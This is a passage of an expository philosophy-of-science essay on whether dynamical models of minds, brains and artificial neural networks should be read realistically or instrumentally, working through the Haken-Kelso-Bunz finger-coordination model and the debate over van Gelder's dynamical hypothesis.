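# Realist and instrumentalist readings of dynamical models of minds and neural networks

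## What dynamical descriptions are, and what it means to take one as true

A dynamical system is a set of variables that change together over time under a rule. The system's state is the values of all its variables at one moment, and its state space is the set of all its possible states. Scientists treat these states as points that can be near or far from each other, so a stretch of behaviour becomes a path through the space. Astronomers have long described the planets this way, with positions and velocities as the variables and the law of gravitation as the rule. In recent decades psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have described people, brains and artificial neural networks in the same terms.

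Suppose a psychologist writes an equation that predicts some human movement well. Realists, who take a successful model to be true, or roughly true, of its target, would conclude that the person is, in this respect, a system of the kind the equation describes. Instrumentalists would conclude only that the equation is useful for understanding and predicting the person. One can accept this second claim, which is about knowledge, while rejecting the first, which is about nature. Both views come in several versions.

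### Two wagging fingers

A person wagging both index fingers at a slow, steady rate can easily keep to either of two patterns. In the in-phase pattern, both fingers flex together and extend together; in the antiphase pattern, one flexes while the other extends. If the person starts in antiphase and speeds up, at some critical rate the fingers slip into the in-phase pattern without any decision to change. They stay in phase when the person slows down again, and someone who starts in phase does not switch at any speed. The neuroscientist Scott Kelso reported the effect in the early 1980s, and it has since become a classroom exercise.

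Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, gave the effect a mathematical form. Their model has one variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is an angle: 0 when the fingers move in phase, π (180 degrees) when they move in antiphase. The state space is therefore a circle. The rule of change is

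dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where the left side is the rate at which φ changes. The letters a and b stand for parameters, quantities that affect the change in φ but that the rule itself leaves alone. Here neither is negative, and what matters is their ratio b/a, which is large when the fingers move slowly and falls as they speed up.

A fixed point is a state at which the rate of change is zero, so a system exactly in that state stays there. Both sine terms are zero at φ = 0 and φ = π, so the two familiar patterns are fixed points at every speed. Because hands are never positioned exactly, it matters whether a fixed point is stable, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

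To find out whether a fixed point attracts or repels nearby paths, one linearises the equation by replacing the curve on the right-hand side with its tangent at that point. The slope of the curve is −a cos φ − 4b cos 2φ. At φ = 0 both cosines equal 1, so the slope is −a − 4b. At φ = π the first cosine is −1 and the second is 1, so the slope is a − 4b. If λ is the slope and ε is a small deviation from the fixed point, then ε changes at the rate λε and so grows or shrinks as e^(λt). The fixed point is an attractor if λ is negative, because the deviation dies away and nearby paths converge, and a repeller if λ is positive, because the deviation grows.

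The slope at 0 is negative whenever a or b is above zero, so the in-phase pattern is always stable. The slope at π is negative only while 4b exceeds a, that is, while b/a is greater than 1/4. Setting a = 1, which merely fixes the unit of time, gives these values:

| b/a | Slope at φ = 0 | Slope at φ = π | A small deviation from antiphase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (slow) | −4.0 | −2.0 | halves every 0.35 time units |
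| 0.50 | −3.0 | −1.0 | halves every 0.69 |
| 0.30 | −2.2 | −0.2 | halves every 3.5 |
| 0.20 | −1.8 | +0.2 | doubles every 3.5 |
| 0.10 (fast) | −1.4 | +0.6 | doubles every 1.2 |

The antiphase attractor becomes a repeller somewhere between the third and fourth rows. Such a change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation. At the threshold, the slope is zero, so the linear approximation can't determine whether the fixed point is stable, but the next term in the expansion, about ε³/2, still pushes φ slowly away from π.

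The full equation has two more fixed points on the slow side of the threshold, where cos φ = −a/4b. Both are repellers, and they mark how far the fingers can stray from antiphase and still return. At b/a = 0.5 they lie 60 degrees on either side of π, at 0.3 only about 34 degrees, and at 0.25 they meet at π and the antiphase attractor disappears. The fingers then move to the one stable pattern left, in-phase. Slowing down restores the antiphase attractor, but φ stays at the in-phase attractor, which has remained stable throughout. Kelso's subjects showed this dependence on history, known as hysteresis.

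The match so far proves little, because Haken, Kelso and Bunz set out to reproduce the two stable patterns and the abrupt switch, as *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips* reports. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, concede that a model which reproduces only what its makers built into it is not worth much. They emphasize the consequences that nobody had built in. One such consequence, which follows from the last column of the table, is that recovery from a disturbance should slow as the threshold approaches, taking ten times as long at 0.3 as at 0.75. Experimenters perturbed people's finger movements at various rates, measured the recovery, and found this slowing. They also found that the natural jitter in relative phase grows near the switch, and that a large enough random kick can set off the switch while antiphase is still stable.

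A further test used limbs with different natural frequencies, such as an arm and a leg. This difference adds a constant to the right-hand side of the equation, which shifts the attractors. With b/a = 0.5 and a constant of 0.1, for instance, the in-phase attractor moves by about 2 degrees and the antiphase attractor by about 6. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments agree with these consequences too.

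Kelso helped to build the theory, so the verdict is not neutral, but the theory could have failed these tests. On the rival view that the brain swaps one stored motor program for another, there is no particular reason to expect recovery to slow down before the switch. However, the slowing supports something more general than the equation. Any system whose fixed point loses stability because its slope passes smoothly through zero will recover more and more slowly as it nears the loss of stability, whatever functions are on the right-hand side of its equation.

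### Does relative phase govern the fingers?

Fuchs and Kelso call the equation an elementary law of movement coordination. The word "law" suggests that relative phase governs what the fingers do. But experimenters calculate relative phase from recordings of each finger's position and velocity, by computing a phase for each finger and subtracting one from the other. This makes relative phase look more like a convenient summary of the fingers' movements than something that governs them.

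The equation's derivation gives some support to the second reading. Haken, Kelso and Bunz also described each finger separately, as an oscillator with a position and a velocity, and joined the two oscillators with a coupling term. This fuller system has a four-dimensional state space. The single equation for φ follows from it if one assumes that the movement's amplitude changes slowly compared with the wagging and drops the faster oscillations from the calculation. Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond in-phase and anti-phase coordination in a model of joint action*, note that all earlier analyses of the model had relied on these approximations. Several different couplings also lead to the same equation for φ (a plain spring between the fingers does not), so knowing that the equation holds is not enough to work out how the fingers are connected. The parameters themselves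 combine other quantities. In one version of the derivation, b is proportional to the square of the movement's amplitude, and since people make smaller movements when they wag faster, b/a falls with speed.

But the pattern survives a change of parts. According to *Multistability and metastability*, the same two stable patterns predominate when a person coordinates two limbs, moves in time with a sound, or coordinates with another person, an avatar or a horse. These cases have no muscles or wiring in common, but they all involve a relation between two rhythms, which relative phase measures. A list of the parts in each case therefore seems unlikely to explain why such different pairs behave alike.

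It helps to split the question. Whether relative phase is real is hardly in doubt, since anyone can measure it. Density is a similar case, and one that Fuchs and Kelso use themselves: it is a ratio of mass to volume, it jumps when water freezes, and few people would call it a fiction. But density does not make water freeze. To say that relative phase *governs* the fingers is to say something stronger, and the equation makes the claim fairly precise. Only φ and the two parameters appear on its right-hand side. If it is true, then two pairs of fingers with the same φ, a and b will change their coordination in the same way, whatever else differs between them. That is a claim about the world, and it can be false. By the model's own derivation it holds only approximately, and it should fail where amplitudes change quickly. (Whether a law of this kind also explains the switch is a separate dispute.)

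### Three claims, and who gives up which

Philosophers have long debated what it means to take a theory as true, mostly with atoms and electrons in mind. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, divide scientific realism into three claims. The semantic claim is that theories should be taken at face value, as statements that are either true or false. The epistemological claim is that accepting a theory means believing it. The metaphysical claim is that accepting a theory commits one to the existence of what it posits, observable or not.

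The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Scientific Realism* describes how realists commonly restrict their belief to theories that are mature and were not devised just to fit the data at hand. Many realists take successful new predictions as the best sign that a theory was not devised that way. The finger model is a fair candidate by this standard because it predicted the slowing and the shifted attractors. A realist about the model believes that φ does relax towards π at roughly the rate 4b − a, and that the relation φ measures is real.

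Classical instrumentalists give up the semantic claim. Logical empiricists of the early twentieth century, including Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, held that a statement about unobservable things, taken literally, could not be true or false. Its meaning came from its ties to observation, so "electron" might mean a white streak in a cloud chamber. The other two claims then no longer apply, because there is nothing left to believe and no posit to be committed to. On this view, the equation for the fingers is only a way to predict their pattern from a speed and a starting pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the difficulties with this theory of meaning insuperable, and few people hold it now. The word "instrumentalism" is still used in a wider sense, for any view on which a model is a tool whose success gives no reason to believe in what it posits. Williams and Drayson use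 the word more or less in that way.

The fictionalist keeps the semantic claim but does not believe that the description is true. The classic source is the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, whose view Toon sets out in *Fiction and scientific knowledge*. For Vaihinger, a fiction is a statement that its users know to be false but keep because it is useful. Toon's example is the model of a gas as tiny billiard balls, which assumes perfectly elastic collisions and no forces between molecules except during collisions. Physicists know that both assumptions are false. The finger model also contains such fictions. It treats the two fingers as identical and, at the level of the single finger, treats flexion as the exact mirror image of extension.

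Such falsehoods alone are not an argument against realism. Williams and Drayson reply that a realist can accept an idealisation as long as the model remains approximately true. The finger model seems to support this, since dropping the assumption that the limbs are identical improved the model and kept relative phase. A fictionalist about relative phase would need a reason to think that this central posit is false, and not only the simplifications around it. But "approximately true" is notoriously hard to define, and a realist who relies on it too often ends up defending very little.

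Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, put forward in 1980, is the most careful of the three positions. Van Fraassen agrees with the realist that theories are literally true or false, but he denies that accepting a theory requires believing all of it. The only belief that acceptance involves is that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that what it implies about observable things and events is true. One may stay agnostic about whether its unobservable posits exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Constructive Empiricism* explains that this is a doctrine about the aim of science. A scientist may still believe in electrons, but science does not require that belief.

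The labels overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Fictionalism* (2007) counts van Fraassen as a fictionalist, although he suspends judgement where Vaihinger disbelieves. It also uses "instrumentalism" for one variety of fictionalism, on which speakers only pretend to assert what they say. It is therefore safer to classify people by which of the three claims they give up than by what they call their view.

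In van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, to observe something is to perceive it with the unaided senses. Seeing a cell through a microscope does not count, because what one sees is an image. But anyone can see whether two fingers move together or in opposition, and *Two dimensionless parameters and a mechanical analogue for the HKB model* describes relative phase, φ, as the simplest observable quantity that characterises coordination. A constructive empiricist can therefore believe a good deal of what the model implies about φ, at least where differences are large enough to see. The attractor is harder to accept. That antiphase is an attractor is a claim about what would happen if something disturbed the fingers, even when nothing does, and empirical adequacy covers only actual observable events. On a strict reading, van Fraassen's position oddly supports belief in every return to antiphase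 that ever happens, but agnosticism about the standing tendency to return. For a brain, the agnosticism would extend much further, because no one can perceive the activity of a nerve cell unaided.

### The same question for artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce its own number. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. The activation vector is the list of the units' numbers at one step or in one layer. Three units with the values 0.2, −1.0 and 0.7 give a point in a three-dimensional space. A large model has thousands of units in a layer, so its state is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. In a recurrent network, each activation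 vector and the next input together determine the next vector, which gives the network a rule of change in the full sense. In networks that pass a vector through a stack of layers, the position in the stack can stand in for time.

The realist can easily show that an artificial neural network instantiates a dynamical system, because programmers wrote the rule of change and an engineer can read off every variable. But thousands of numbers are too many to understand by reading them, so researchers look for a few collective quantities and describe the network's behaviour in terms of attractors in that smaller space. These quantities relate to the activation vector roughly as relative phase relates to the muscles and joints of two hands. Complete access to the variables does not by itself settle whether the collective quantities govern what the network does or only summarise it for the people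 who study it.

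## The realist case: cognitive agents are dynamical systems

In 1998 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that quantities such as relative phase can really govern behaviour, and that people and other animals may well be dynamical systems. He called this the dynamical hypothesis. On the rival computational hypothesis, people are digital computers that manipulate symbols according to rules. Van Gelder traced the dispute back to the early modern philosophers Thomas Hobbes and David Hume. Hobbes took thinking to be a kind of calculation, while Hume hoped for laws of the mind like Newton's laws of motion, with ideas attracting one another in proportion to their similarity. Van Gelder wanted to state what would have to be true for Hume to be right, and to show that only sustained empirical research could settle whether he was.

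### Objects, systems and a Macintosh

Van Gelder uses "system" to mean a set of variables that depend on one another as they change. The solar system of classical mechanics, for example, is the set of positions and momentums of the sun and planets, not the bodies themselves. A person is likewise not a set of variables, so van Gelder reads the "are" in "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as instantiation. An object instantiates a system when all the system's variables are features of that object. Any object instantiates many systems at once.

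The variables of a concrete system, such as the solar system, are features of the world that change in real time. Abstract systems are pieces of mathematics, such as the equation for φ. A concrete system realizes an abstract one when the two have the same structure. A lower-level concrete system implements a higher-level one when the lower-level variables make up the higher-level ones.

Van Gelder keeps these relations apart with the example of a Macintosh that calculates his taxes. Strictly speaking, the machine on the desk is neither a dynamical system nor a digital computer, because it is an object. It instantiates an enormously complex electrical system, which is dynamical, and it also instantiates a digital computer, whose variables are symbols. The electrical system implements the digital one. The two are not identical, since sets are identical only if they have the same members, and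 these two do not even have the same number of variables. The wagging fingers fit the same scheme:

| Relation | What it connects | Macintosh | Fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantiation | An object and a concrete system | The machine and the digital computer that works out the tax | The person and the changing relative phase |
| Implementation | A lower-level and a higher-level concrete system | Electrical quantities and the symbols they make up | The fingers' positions and velocities, and their relative phase |
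| Realization | A concrete system and an abstract one | The working digital computer and its program, taken as mathematics | The person's relative phase and the equation for φ |

This vocabulary gives the realist an answer to the worry that relative phase merely summarises what the fingers do. Relative phase is a construction out of positions and velocities, just as the Macintosh's symbols are a construction out of electrical quantities. But van Gelder thinks of concrete systems as slices of the causal organization of nature, which has many levels, so a high-level variable can belong to it as much as a low-level one. Scientists choose which variables to study, but they do not choose whether those variables depend on one another, or how. (Some critics replied that, given a contrived enough correspondence, any object instantiates any system.)

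### Distances that make a difference

On the broad definition of a dynamical system, the Macintosh at work on the taxes counts as one too, since its state changes over time under a rule. The dynamical hypothesis would then be no alternative to the computational one. Van Gelder avoids this by equating dynamical systems with *quantitative* systems, in which distances between states or times make a difference to behaviour. A system can be quantitative in three ways, each more demanding than the one before:

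1. It is quantitative in state if there is a metric on its states to which its behaviour is systematically related. A metric is a rule that gives a distance for every pair of states. The distance from a state to itself is zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state is never shorter.
2. It is quantitative in state and time together if the amount by which its state changes depends systematically on how much time passes. Such a system has rates of change.
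3. It is rate-dependent if its rates of change depend on current rates of change, so that its variables include velocities as well as positions. The solar system is the classic case.

The equation for φ meets the first two conditions. Close to antiphase, a four-degree deviation shrinks about twice as fast as a two-degree one, and at a given wagging speed a deviation takes a definite time to halve. The fuller description of the fingers, which includes each finger's velocity, also meets the third condition. Van Gelder therefore treats being dynamical as a matter of degree.

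A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a digital computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. Two symbols are either the same or different, and no degree of difference between them affects what the machine does next. The numbers that label its steps only mark their order, and van Gelder remarks that names from the New York telephone directory would serve just as well. After two critics devised a metric that Turing machines satisfy, he added that one must be able to specify the metric without first knowing how the system behaves.

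### A decision as a moving quantity

Finger-wagging is an easy case for the hypothesis because limbs obviously move through space. Van Gelder's second example is Decision Field Theory, a model of how people choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published it in 1993.

The model weights the possible gains and losses of each action by how much attention the person gives them. The result is the action's valence, its anticipated value at that moment. As attention shifts, the valences change. The model adds up each action's valences over time to get a preference for that action, and the person acts when one preference reaches a threshold.

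Suppose someone must choose between a well-paid job far away and a worse-paid one nearby. In a simplified version of the model, let P be the preference for the distant job over the nearby one. At each step, P becomes 0.9 times its old value plus the current difference in valence. If the person thinks about pay for two steps and then about the commute for three, the valence differences might be 2, 2, −3, −3 and −3. P then takes the values 2, 3.8, 0.4, −2.6 and −5.4. A person in a hurry, who acts as soon as P passes 3 or −3, takes the distant job at the second step. A more patient person, with a threshold of 5, takes the nearby job at the fifth. Both people face the same gains and losses and differ only in how much time they allow themselves. A theory that only computes which option is worth more has no obvious way to explain why they choose differently.

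Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objected that Busemeyer and Townsend themselves describe their theory as computational, with a neural system carrying out the computations. This damaged van Gelder's earlier claim that cognition is not computation at all. By 1998, van Gelder claimed only that cognition is not *digital* computation, which leaves room for dynamical systems that compute without being digital computers.

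Eliasmith raised a second objection in 1998 that is harder for a realist to answer. Nobody knows how to measure valence in a real decision-maker the way physicists measure angular velocity. Unlike the evidence for relative phase, the evidence for valences comes largely from the choices they are supposed to explain. Van Gelder concedes that in some models of cognition the individual variables correspond to no real quantity, and only larger structures such as attractors match anything in the agent. If so, a model can succeed without revealing which system the agent instantiates.

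### The nature hypothesis and the knowledge hypothesis

Van Gelder divides the dynamical hypothesis into two parts. The nature hypothesis is that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. The knowledge hypothesis concerns cognitive science, and is "that we can and should understand cognition dynamically".

He claims that for each kind of cognitive performance a natural agent exhibits, the agent instantiates some quantitative system "at the highest relevant level of causal organization", and performances of that kind are behaviours of that system. He also claims that scientists can and should understand this organization by building dynamical models, using the mathematics of dynamics and adopting a broadly dynamical perspective.

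An agent is therefore many dynamical systems, one for finger coordination, another for decisions, and so on. The variables in these systems need not be low-level, like the firing rates of nerve cells, and some may lie outside the agent. For instance, ecological psychologists treat visually guided walking as change in a system that includes the pattern of light flowing past the walker.

The phrase about the highest relevant level keeps the nature hypothesis from being trivial. *The Dynamicist Landscape* (2023) objects that the dynamical hypothesis as stated applies to every system, and so does not say what makes cognitive systems distinct. The objection is fair against the bare slogan but weaker against the full statement, which does not apply to a Macintosh. Its circuits are dynamical, but at the level at which it calculates taxes it is a digital computer. The hypothesis does leave cognition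 undefined, but van Gelder never set out to define it. He compares the hypothesis with the doctrine that living things consist of cells, which is true of life on Earth without being a definition of life. For the same reason, he restricts the hypothesis to natural agents, meaning evolved, biological ones, and takes no stand on whether a digital computer could think.

Neither half of the hypothesis entails the other. All four combinations are possible for any given kind of performance:

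| Nature hypothesis | Knowledge hypothesis | A possible case |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Finger coordination, if relative phase does change roughly as the equation describes and dynamical models explain it best |
| True | False | A quantitative system too complicated and too changeable for anyone to model usefully |
| False | True | A digital process with too many rules to follow, which people understand best through a smooth equation |
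| False | False | Mental arithmetic, if people do it by manipulating symbols in their heads and psychologists understand it best that way |

The computer scientist Herbert Jaeger thought whole agents might be systems of the kind in the second row. Fast, random input drives them, they have very many variables, and the laws that govern them change as the brain rewires itself. Jaeger called such systems "wild" and argued that the mathematics of the time could not capture them. Van Gelder replied that by "dynamics" he meant a suitably expanded future version of the field. But nothing guarantees that this expansion will happen or that people will be able to use it.

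An example from Gregory Mulhauser illustrates the third row. A Macintosh displays balls bouncing across its screen, and equations for elastic collisions are probably the best predictor of where they will go, although there are no balls in the machine. A realist could answer that the program stores each ball's position and velocity, and that these quantities depend on one another much as the equations describe. But if the machine were only playing back a stored film, the equations would predict the picture just as well, even though no ball's position would affect where it appears next.

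Whether the third row is possible depends on the word "understand". In van Gelder's compact statement, scientists are to understand the agent's causal organization dynamically. If one can understand only what is really there, then the knowledge hypothesis already contains most of the nature hypothesis. But if a false but illuminating model can also give understanding, the knowledge hypothesis can be true even if the nature hypothesis is false. Van Gelder's account of models leans towards this looser reading, since he says that a model gives insight because it simplifies.

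### From "best described as" to "to be"

Van Gelder separates the two hypotheses, but he holds that the best evidence for the nature hypothesis would be the truth of the knowledge hypothesis. This follows from his view of modelling, in which researchers specify an abstract dynamical system, compute its behaviour (usually on a digital computer) and compare the results with data from people. The closer the match, the more reason they have to think that the person is similar in structure to the model. Nobody can directly inspect the highest level of a person's causal organization, so the success of models has to serve as the evidence.

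He writes that a great range of natural phenomena have turned out to be "best described as – that is ..." a matter of quantities changing together. The words "that is, to be" mark an inference from how the phenomena are best described to what they are. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, and it needs at least three assumptions.

To infer that the best description is true, a realist must assume that the true account is among those scientists have compared. The best of a poor selection may still be false, as van Fraassen argued against scientific realists generally. The realist must also assume that the features that make a description best are signs of truth. Van Gelder accepts that scientists favour simple and elegant theories and regards this as part of scientific rationality, but a realist still has to explain why a simple description of a brain should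 be true.

The remaining assumption is that a false account would not have done as well. The philosopher James Garson challenged this. Researchers learn what most dynamical models imply by simulating them on digital computers, so each simulated model has a digital counterpart that, as far as anyone can tell, produces the same behaviour. Garson concluded that one can choose between them only by finding out how brains carry out the process. He compared the case to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles with which ancient astronomers predicted the planets' paths. Epicycles can be made to match Newton's predictions, and one reason to reject them is that nothing known about matter allows for the giant rings and pivots they would need.

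Van Gelder answered that the simulation produces only descriptions of the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. When a computer calculates the path of a falling body, for example, nothing in the computer falls. This is true, but it helps less with decisions than with falling bodies, because an experimenter records a decision-maker's choice and the time it took, and a digital system could produce both. Van Gelder would then have to appeal to simplicity.

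But the nature hypothesis is easier to support than this suggests, because it requires only that *some* quantitative system be responsible for the performance, not that any particular model be true. Many different equations would produce the slowing seen before the finger switch, and all of them describe quantitative systems. So for finger coordination, the nature hypothesis may be better supported than any one of those equations.

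Van Gelder also thinks realism is the natural starting point. People ordinarily suppose that the planets move as they do because there really is a solar system with a certain causal structure, and that a calculator gives the right answers because it really is a certain kind of digital computer. He sees no reason to treat minds differently without a powerful argument. This puts the burden of proof on critics of realism, but it doesn't help decide whether a mind is more like the solar system or the calculator.

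### Four arguments, and which hypothesis they support

Van Gelder gives four general arguments for the dynamical hypothesis and says that none is decisive. He begins with the track record of dynamics, arguably the most widely used explanatory framework in science. He admits that this record carries little weight on its own, because cognition differs from other phenomena in important ways, so he combines it with the successes of dynamical models in cognitive science.

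Those successes have since grown. *From Cognitive Agents to Cognitive Systems* (2024) attributes the development of the hypothesis to parallel advances in theory, methods and findings. Paxton, in *The Dynamical Hypothesis in Situ*, describes how the dynamical approach has enriched theories of coordination between people. These successes are good evidence for the knowledge hypothesis, at least in those fields. They support the nature hypothesis only if we can infer that cognitive agents are dynamical systems from the fact that they are best described as such. There is also a selection effect, because researchers tend to apply a method where they expect it to work.

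The argument from time bears more directly on what agents are. Cognition happens in real time, and timing is often critical, especially when people interact with events around them. Digital computation also takes time, and the cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn pointed out that some computational models predict how long people take. Van Gelder's reply relies on the roboticist Tim Smithers's distinction between processes that happen *over* time and processes that happen *in* time. Demerit points accumulate on a driver's licence over time, since the intervals between them hardly matter, whereas jazz musicians improvise together in time, since playing the same notes at different moments would change the music.

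If a performance is like jazz in this respect, then amounts of time matter to it, which is part of being a quantitative system. This is the strongest of the four arguments for the nature hypothesis, but only for performances where timing is part of the process itself. The finger switch clearly qualifies because it occurs at a critical rate, but it is much less clear that long division does.

Van Gelder's third argument is that cognition is embedded in a nervous system, a body and an environment. If all of these turn out to be dynamical, scientists will find it easier to relate cognition to them if it is dynamical too. This is a reason to want a dynamical account, so it supports the knowledge hypothesis. It is weak support for the nature hypothesis, because a digital computer, such as the Macintosh in van Gelder's own example, also runs on electrical circuits in a world of moving bodies, and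 engineers routinely connect the digital and physical levels.

The argument from self-organization is similar. No architect designed the structure of natural agents, so it must have arisen and maintained itself, which seems to require many components acting on one another simultaneously. Dynamical systems theory is the main mathematical framework for such processes. Van Gelder concludes that scientists must *understand* agents as dynamical systems, because otherwise their account of what cognition is will not fit with their account of how it arises. As worded, this is the knowledge hypothesis. The nature hypothesis doesn't follow, because a process of one kind can produce a structure of another. For example, no engineer designed genes either, yet heredity depends on discrete units. Eric Dietrich and Arthur Markman used genes in a different argument, that any process that compares information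 must work on discrete packets. Van Gelder rejected that argument on the grounds that a pair of balance scales compares weights without dividing them into packets, but this doesn't show that self-organization cannot produce a digital system.

### Could the hypothesis turn out false?

Randall Beer, who studies simple simulated agents and favours dynamical methods, doubted in 1998 that the knowledge hypothesis was a scientific hypothesis in the usual sense. He wrote that it makes no prediction that an experiment could refute and only expresses an intuition about which framework will succeed. He saw the whole dispute as being about which stance to take towards an agent. The psychologists Nick Braisby, Richard Cooper and Bradley Franks called the dynamical hypothesis too imprecise to be falsifiable. Their main complaint was that van Gelder never specifies the highest relevant level. A defender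 could therefore answer any counterexample by moving to another level.

Van Gelder replied that very general hypotheses cannot be tested on their own. The hypothesis that natural selection produced all biological complexity makes no specific prediction until biologists add further assumptions, and they can always blame those assumptions if the prediction fails. But it does predict that the best explanations of complexity will, in the long run, appeal to natural selection. Similarly, the dynamical hypothesis predicts that the best accounts of cognition will be dynamical in form. If, after long investigation, cognitive scientists have in practice abandoned dynamical models for something else, that will show the hypothesis is false. He also said that the highest level varies with the performance being explained, just as it is the tectonic plate in geography and the molecule in photosynthesis.

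The comparison with natural selection is reasonable, and it shows why a single experiment need not be able to refute so broad a claim. But "the long run" has no end date. In 2025 the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* was still collecting papers on the hypothesis's advances, critiques and prospects, including *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use* (Gregoromichelaki and Mills, 2025). The phrase "dynamical in form" is also very broad. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer now argues that dynamical approaches are too varied to fit a single hypothesis, and that the bare mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a theory of anything. If so, the prediction could come true without supporting any particular view of the mind.

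Another difficulty is that van Gelder's prediction is about the future of science, so it tests the knowledge hypothesis. If scientists do settle on dynamical models, it might be because the models are true of people, or because humans find them easier to use than the truth. Van Gelder's test cannot distinguish between these explanations unless one already accepts that whatever is best described as a dynamical system is one.

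More specific tests are possible, but they require defenders to say in advance which performances they mean. The cognitive scientist David Noelle suggested a test that looks hard for the dynamical hypothesis, which is to explain how people follow arbitrary rules they have just been told. Noelle had built a network model that follows such rules and also reproduces the way similar examples interfere with people's rule-following. A computational account may well be best for simple instructions carried out correctly over a few seconds, but the dynamical account does better once the interference is included. Noelle therefore proposed that a model should also have to fit with good models of related performances and with what is known about the brain. Van Gelder agreed that such fit matters, but left scientists to judge what counts as a single kind of performance.

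## The instrumentalist case: dynamics as a tool or stance

In commentaries published with van Gelder's hypothesis in 1998, Randall Beer, Steven Quartz and Bruce Bridgeman each objected to having a nature hypothesis at all. They thought that the choice between dynamics and computation concerns how scientists should study people, and that van Gelder had mistaken it for a question about what people are. None of the three replied that people are digital computers. Some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

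### Beer: two frameworks that fit too much

Beer is sympathetic to dynamical research and objects only to how van Gelder distinguishes dynamical systems from computational ones. Van Gelder asks whether distances between states make a difference to behaviour, and Beer thinks this test doesn't separate the two. Digital computers operate on whole numbers, which have distances between them. Some dynamical systems have separate, countable states, such as cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch between a few values according to their neighbours. Researchers can also divide the output of a smoothly changing system into symbols and describe the sequence in computational terms. Because each framework can be applied to the other's systems, Beer concludes that there is "no empirical fact of the matter" about whether an agent is computational or dynamical.

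Beer asks how anyone could tell whether a system that jumps around its state space is chaotic or is following a formal rule that has nothing to do with distance. The doubling map, a standard example, shows why this is hard. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. If a second sequence starts from 0.301, the gap of 0.001 doubles at every step, and after eight steps the first sequence is at 0.8 and the second at 0.056 (a gap of 0.256, if 1 and 0 count as the same point). This rapid growth of small distances is characteristic of chaos. But in binary notation, doubling a number moves all its digits one place to the left, so the whole rule becomes "delete the first digit after the point". That rule produces exactly the same sequence by manipulating symbols, without referring to distance.

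Van Gelder first answered the point about whole numbers. A Turing machine's variables are the state and position of its head and the contents of its tape, not the numbers it calculates with, so distances between those numbers need not be distances between the machine's states. He answered the question about chaos by distinguishing what is true from how one can tell, using an analogy with banknotes. A genuine note is one that the official mint produced, so a good forgery is still a forgery even if it is indistinguishable from a genuine note for all practical purposes.

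The analogy answers the question as Beer put it, because being unable to tell two things apart doesn't show that they are the same. But everyone agrees that a banknote is genuine or not because of where it was made, whereas Beer doubts that anything comparable settles the matter for a mind. The analogy relies on the assumption that something does, which is what van Gelder needs to show.

He could have given a better answer from his own definitions, which require a concrete system to change as it does *because of* the properties in its rule. These properties are distances for a dynamical system and digits for a digital computer. Suppose two machines run the doubling map, one storing the number as a single voltage and the other as a row of on-off switches. A slight disturbance to the first machine's voltage doubles at every step, while a slight disturbance to the voltage across one of the second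 machine's switches has no effect because the switch stays on or off as before. The machines may print the same numbers for a few steps, but an experimenter can find out which properties drive each one.

So Beer seems to be right that rules on paper can belong to both kinds at once. Extending that conclusion to physical things requires a further argument. Even if an agent met both definitions, there would still be a fact about which kind it belonged to, namely both. Van Gelder allows for such cases, just as an orange can be both a Valencia and expensive, but he expects them to be trivial or contrived. If they turned out to be common, the nature hypothesis would be less interesting, but it would still be true or false.

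Beer thinks the real dispute is over the most "insightful, explanatory, penetrating, and parsimonious stance" to take towards an agent. Someone who takes the computational stance asks how the agent extracts, stores and manipulates information. Someone who takes the dynamical stance asks how the agent, its body and its surroundings together produce a path of behaviour, and how stable that path is. The two will run different experiments. Beer favours the dynamical stance, partly because it includes time from the start and partly because it assumes less.

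The only claim Beer stops treating as true or false is a very general one, so his view is compatible with realism about particular models. Someone could agree with him that "dynamical or computational?" has no answer and still believe that the relative phase of two fingers relaxes towards antiphase at the rate the finger model gives.

### Quartz: levels of explanation

Quartz could not find the crucial distinction among the many that van Gelder drew. He objected in particular to the claim that a Macintosh is a dynamical system in one sense but not in another, writing that in matters of ontology it either is one or is not.

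Quartz's remedy is to talk about levels of explanation. A digital computer is a dynamical system at some level, but whether an explanation needs that level depends on the question. We need only the program to explain how the machine works out a tax bill and why every other machine running that program gets the same result, but we may need the circuits to explain why it crashed. Quartz therefore reads the two hypotheses as rival policies. Computationalists think that explanations in terms of meaning never need to refer to lower levels, while dynamicists deny this and try to combine the levels.

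Van Gelder called the either-or choice too blunt, and he was right, since one machine can instantiate an electrical system and a digital one at once. He also observed that combining levels is not specifically dynamical, so on Quartz's reading the dynamical hypothesis could be true even if nobody modelled agents as dynamical systems. Quartz's proposal is hardly instrumentalism, because a realist can accept that different questions require different levels, provided that the levels are real.

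### Bridgeman: models and nothing more

The psychologist Bridgeman went furthest, complaining that van Gelder treats dynamical systems "as if they were real objects, rather than mathematical models of real-world machinery". One of his examples was van Gelder's diagram of Decision Field Theory, a model in which a preference builds up until it triggers a choice. Bridgeman saw the diagram as a slightly altered Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, with a couple of feedback calculations added at the end. So van Gelder's prime example of a dynamical system looked to Bridgeman like the ancestor of a family of computational models.

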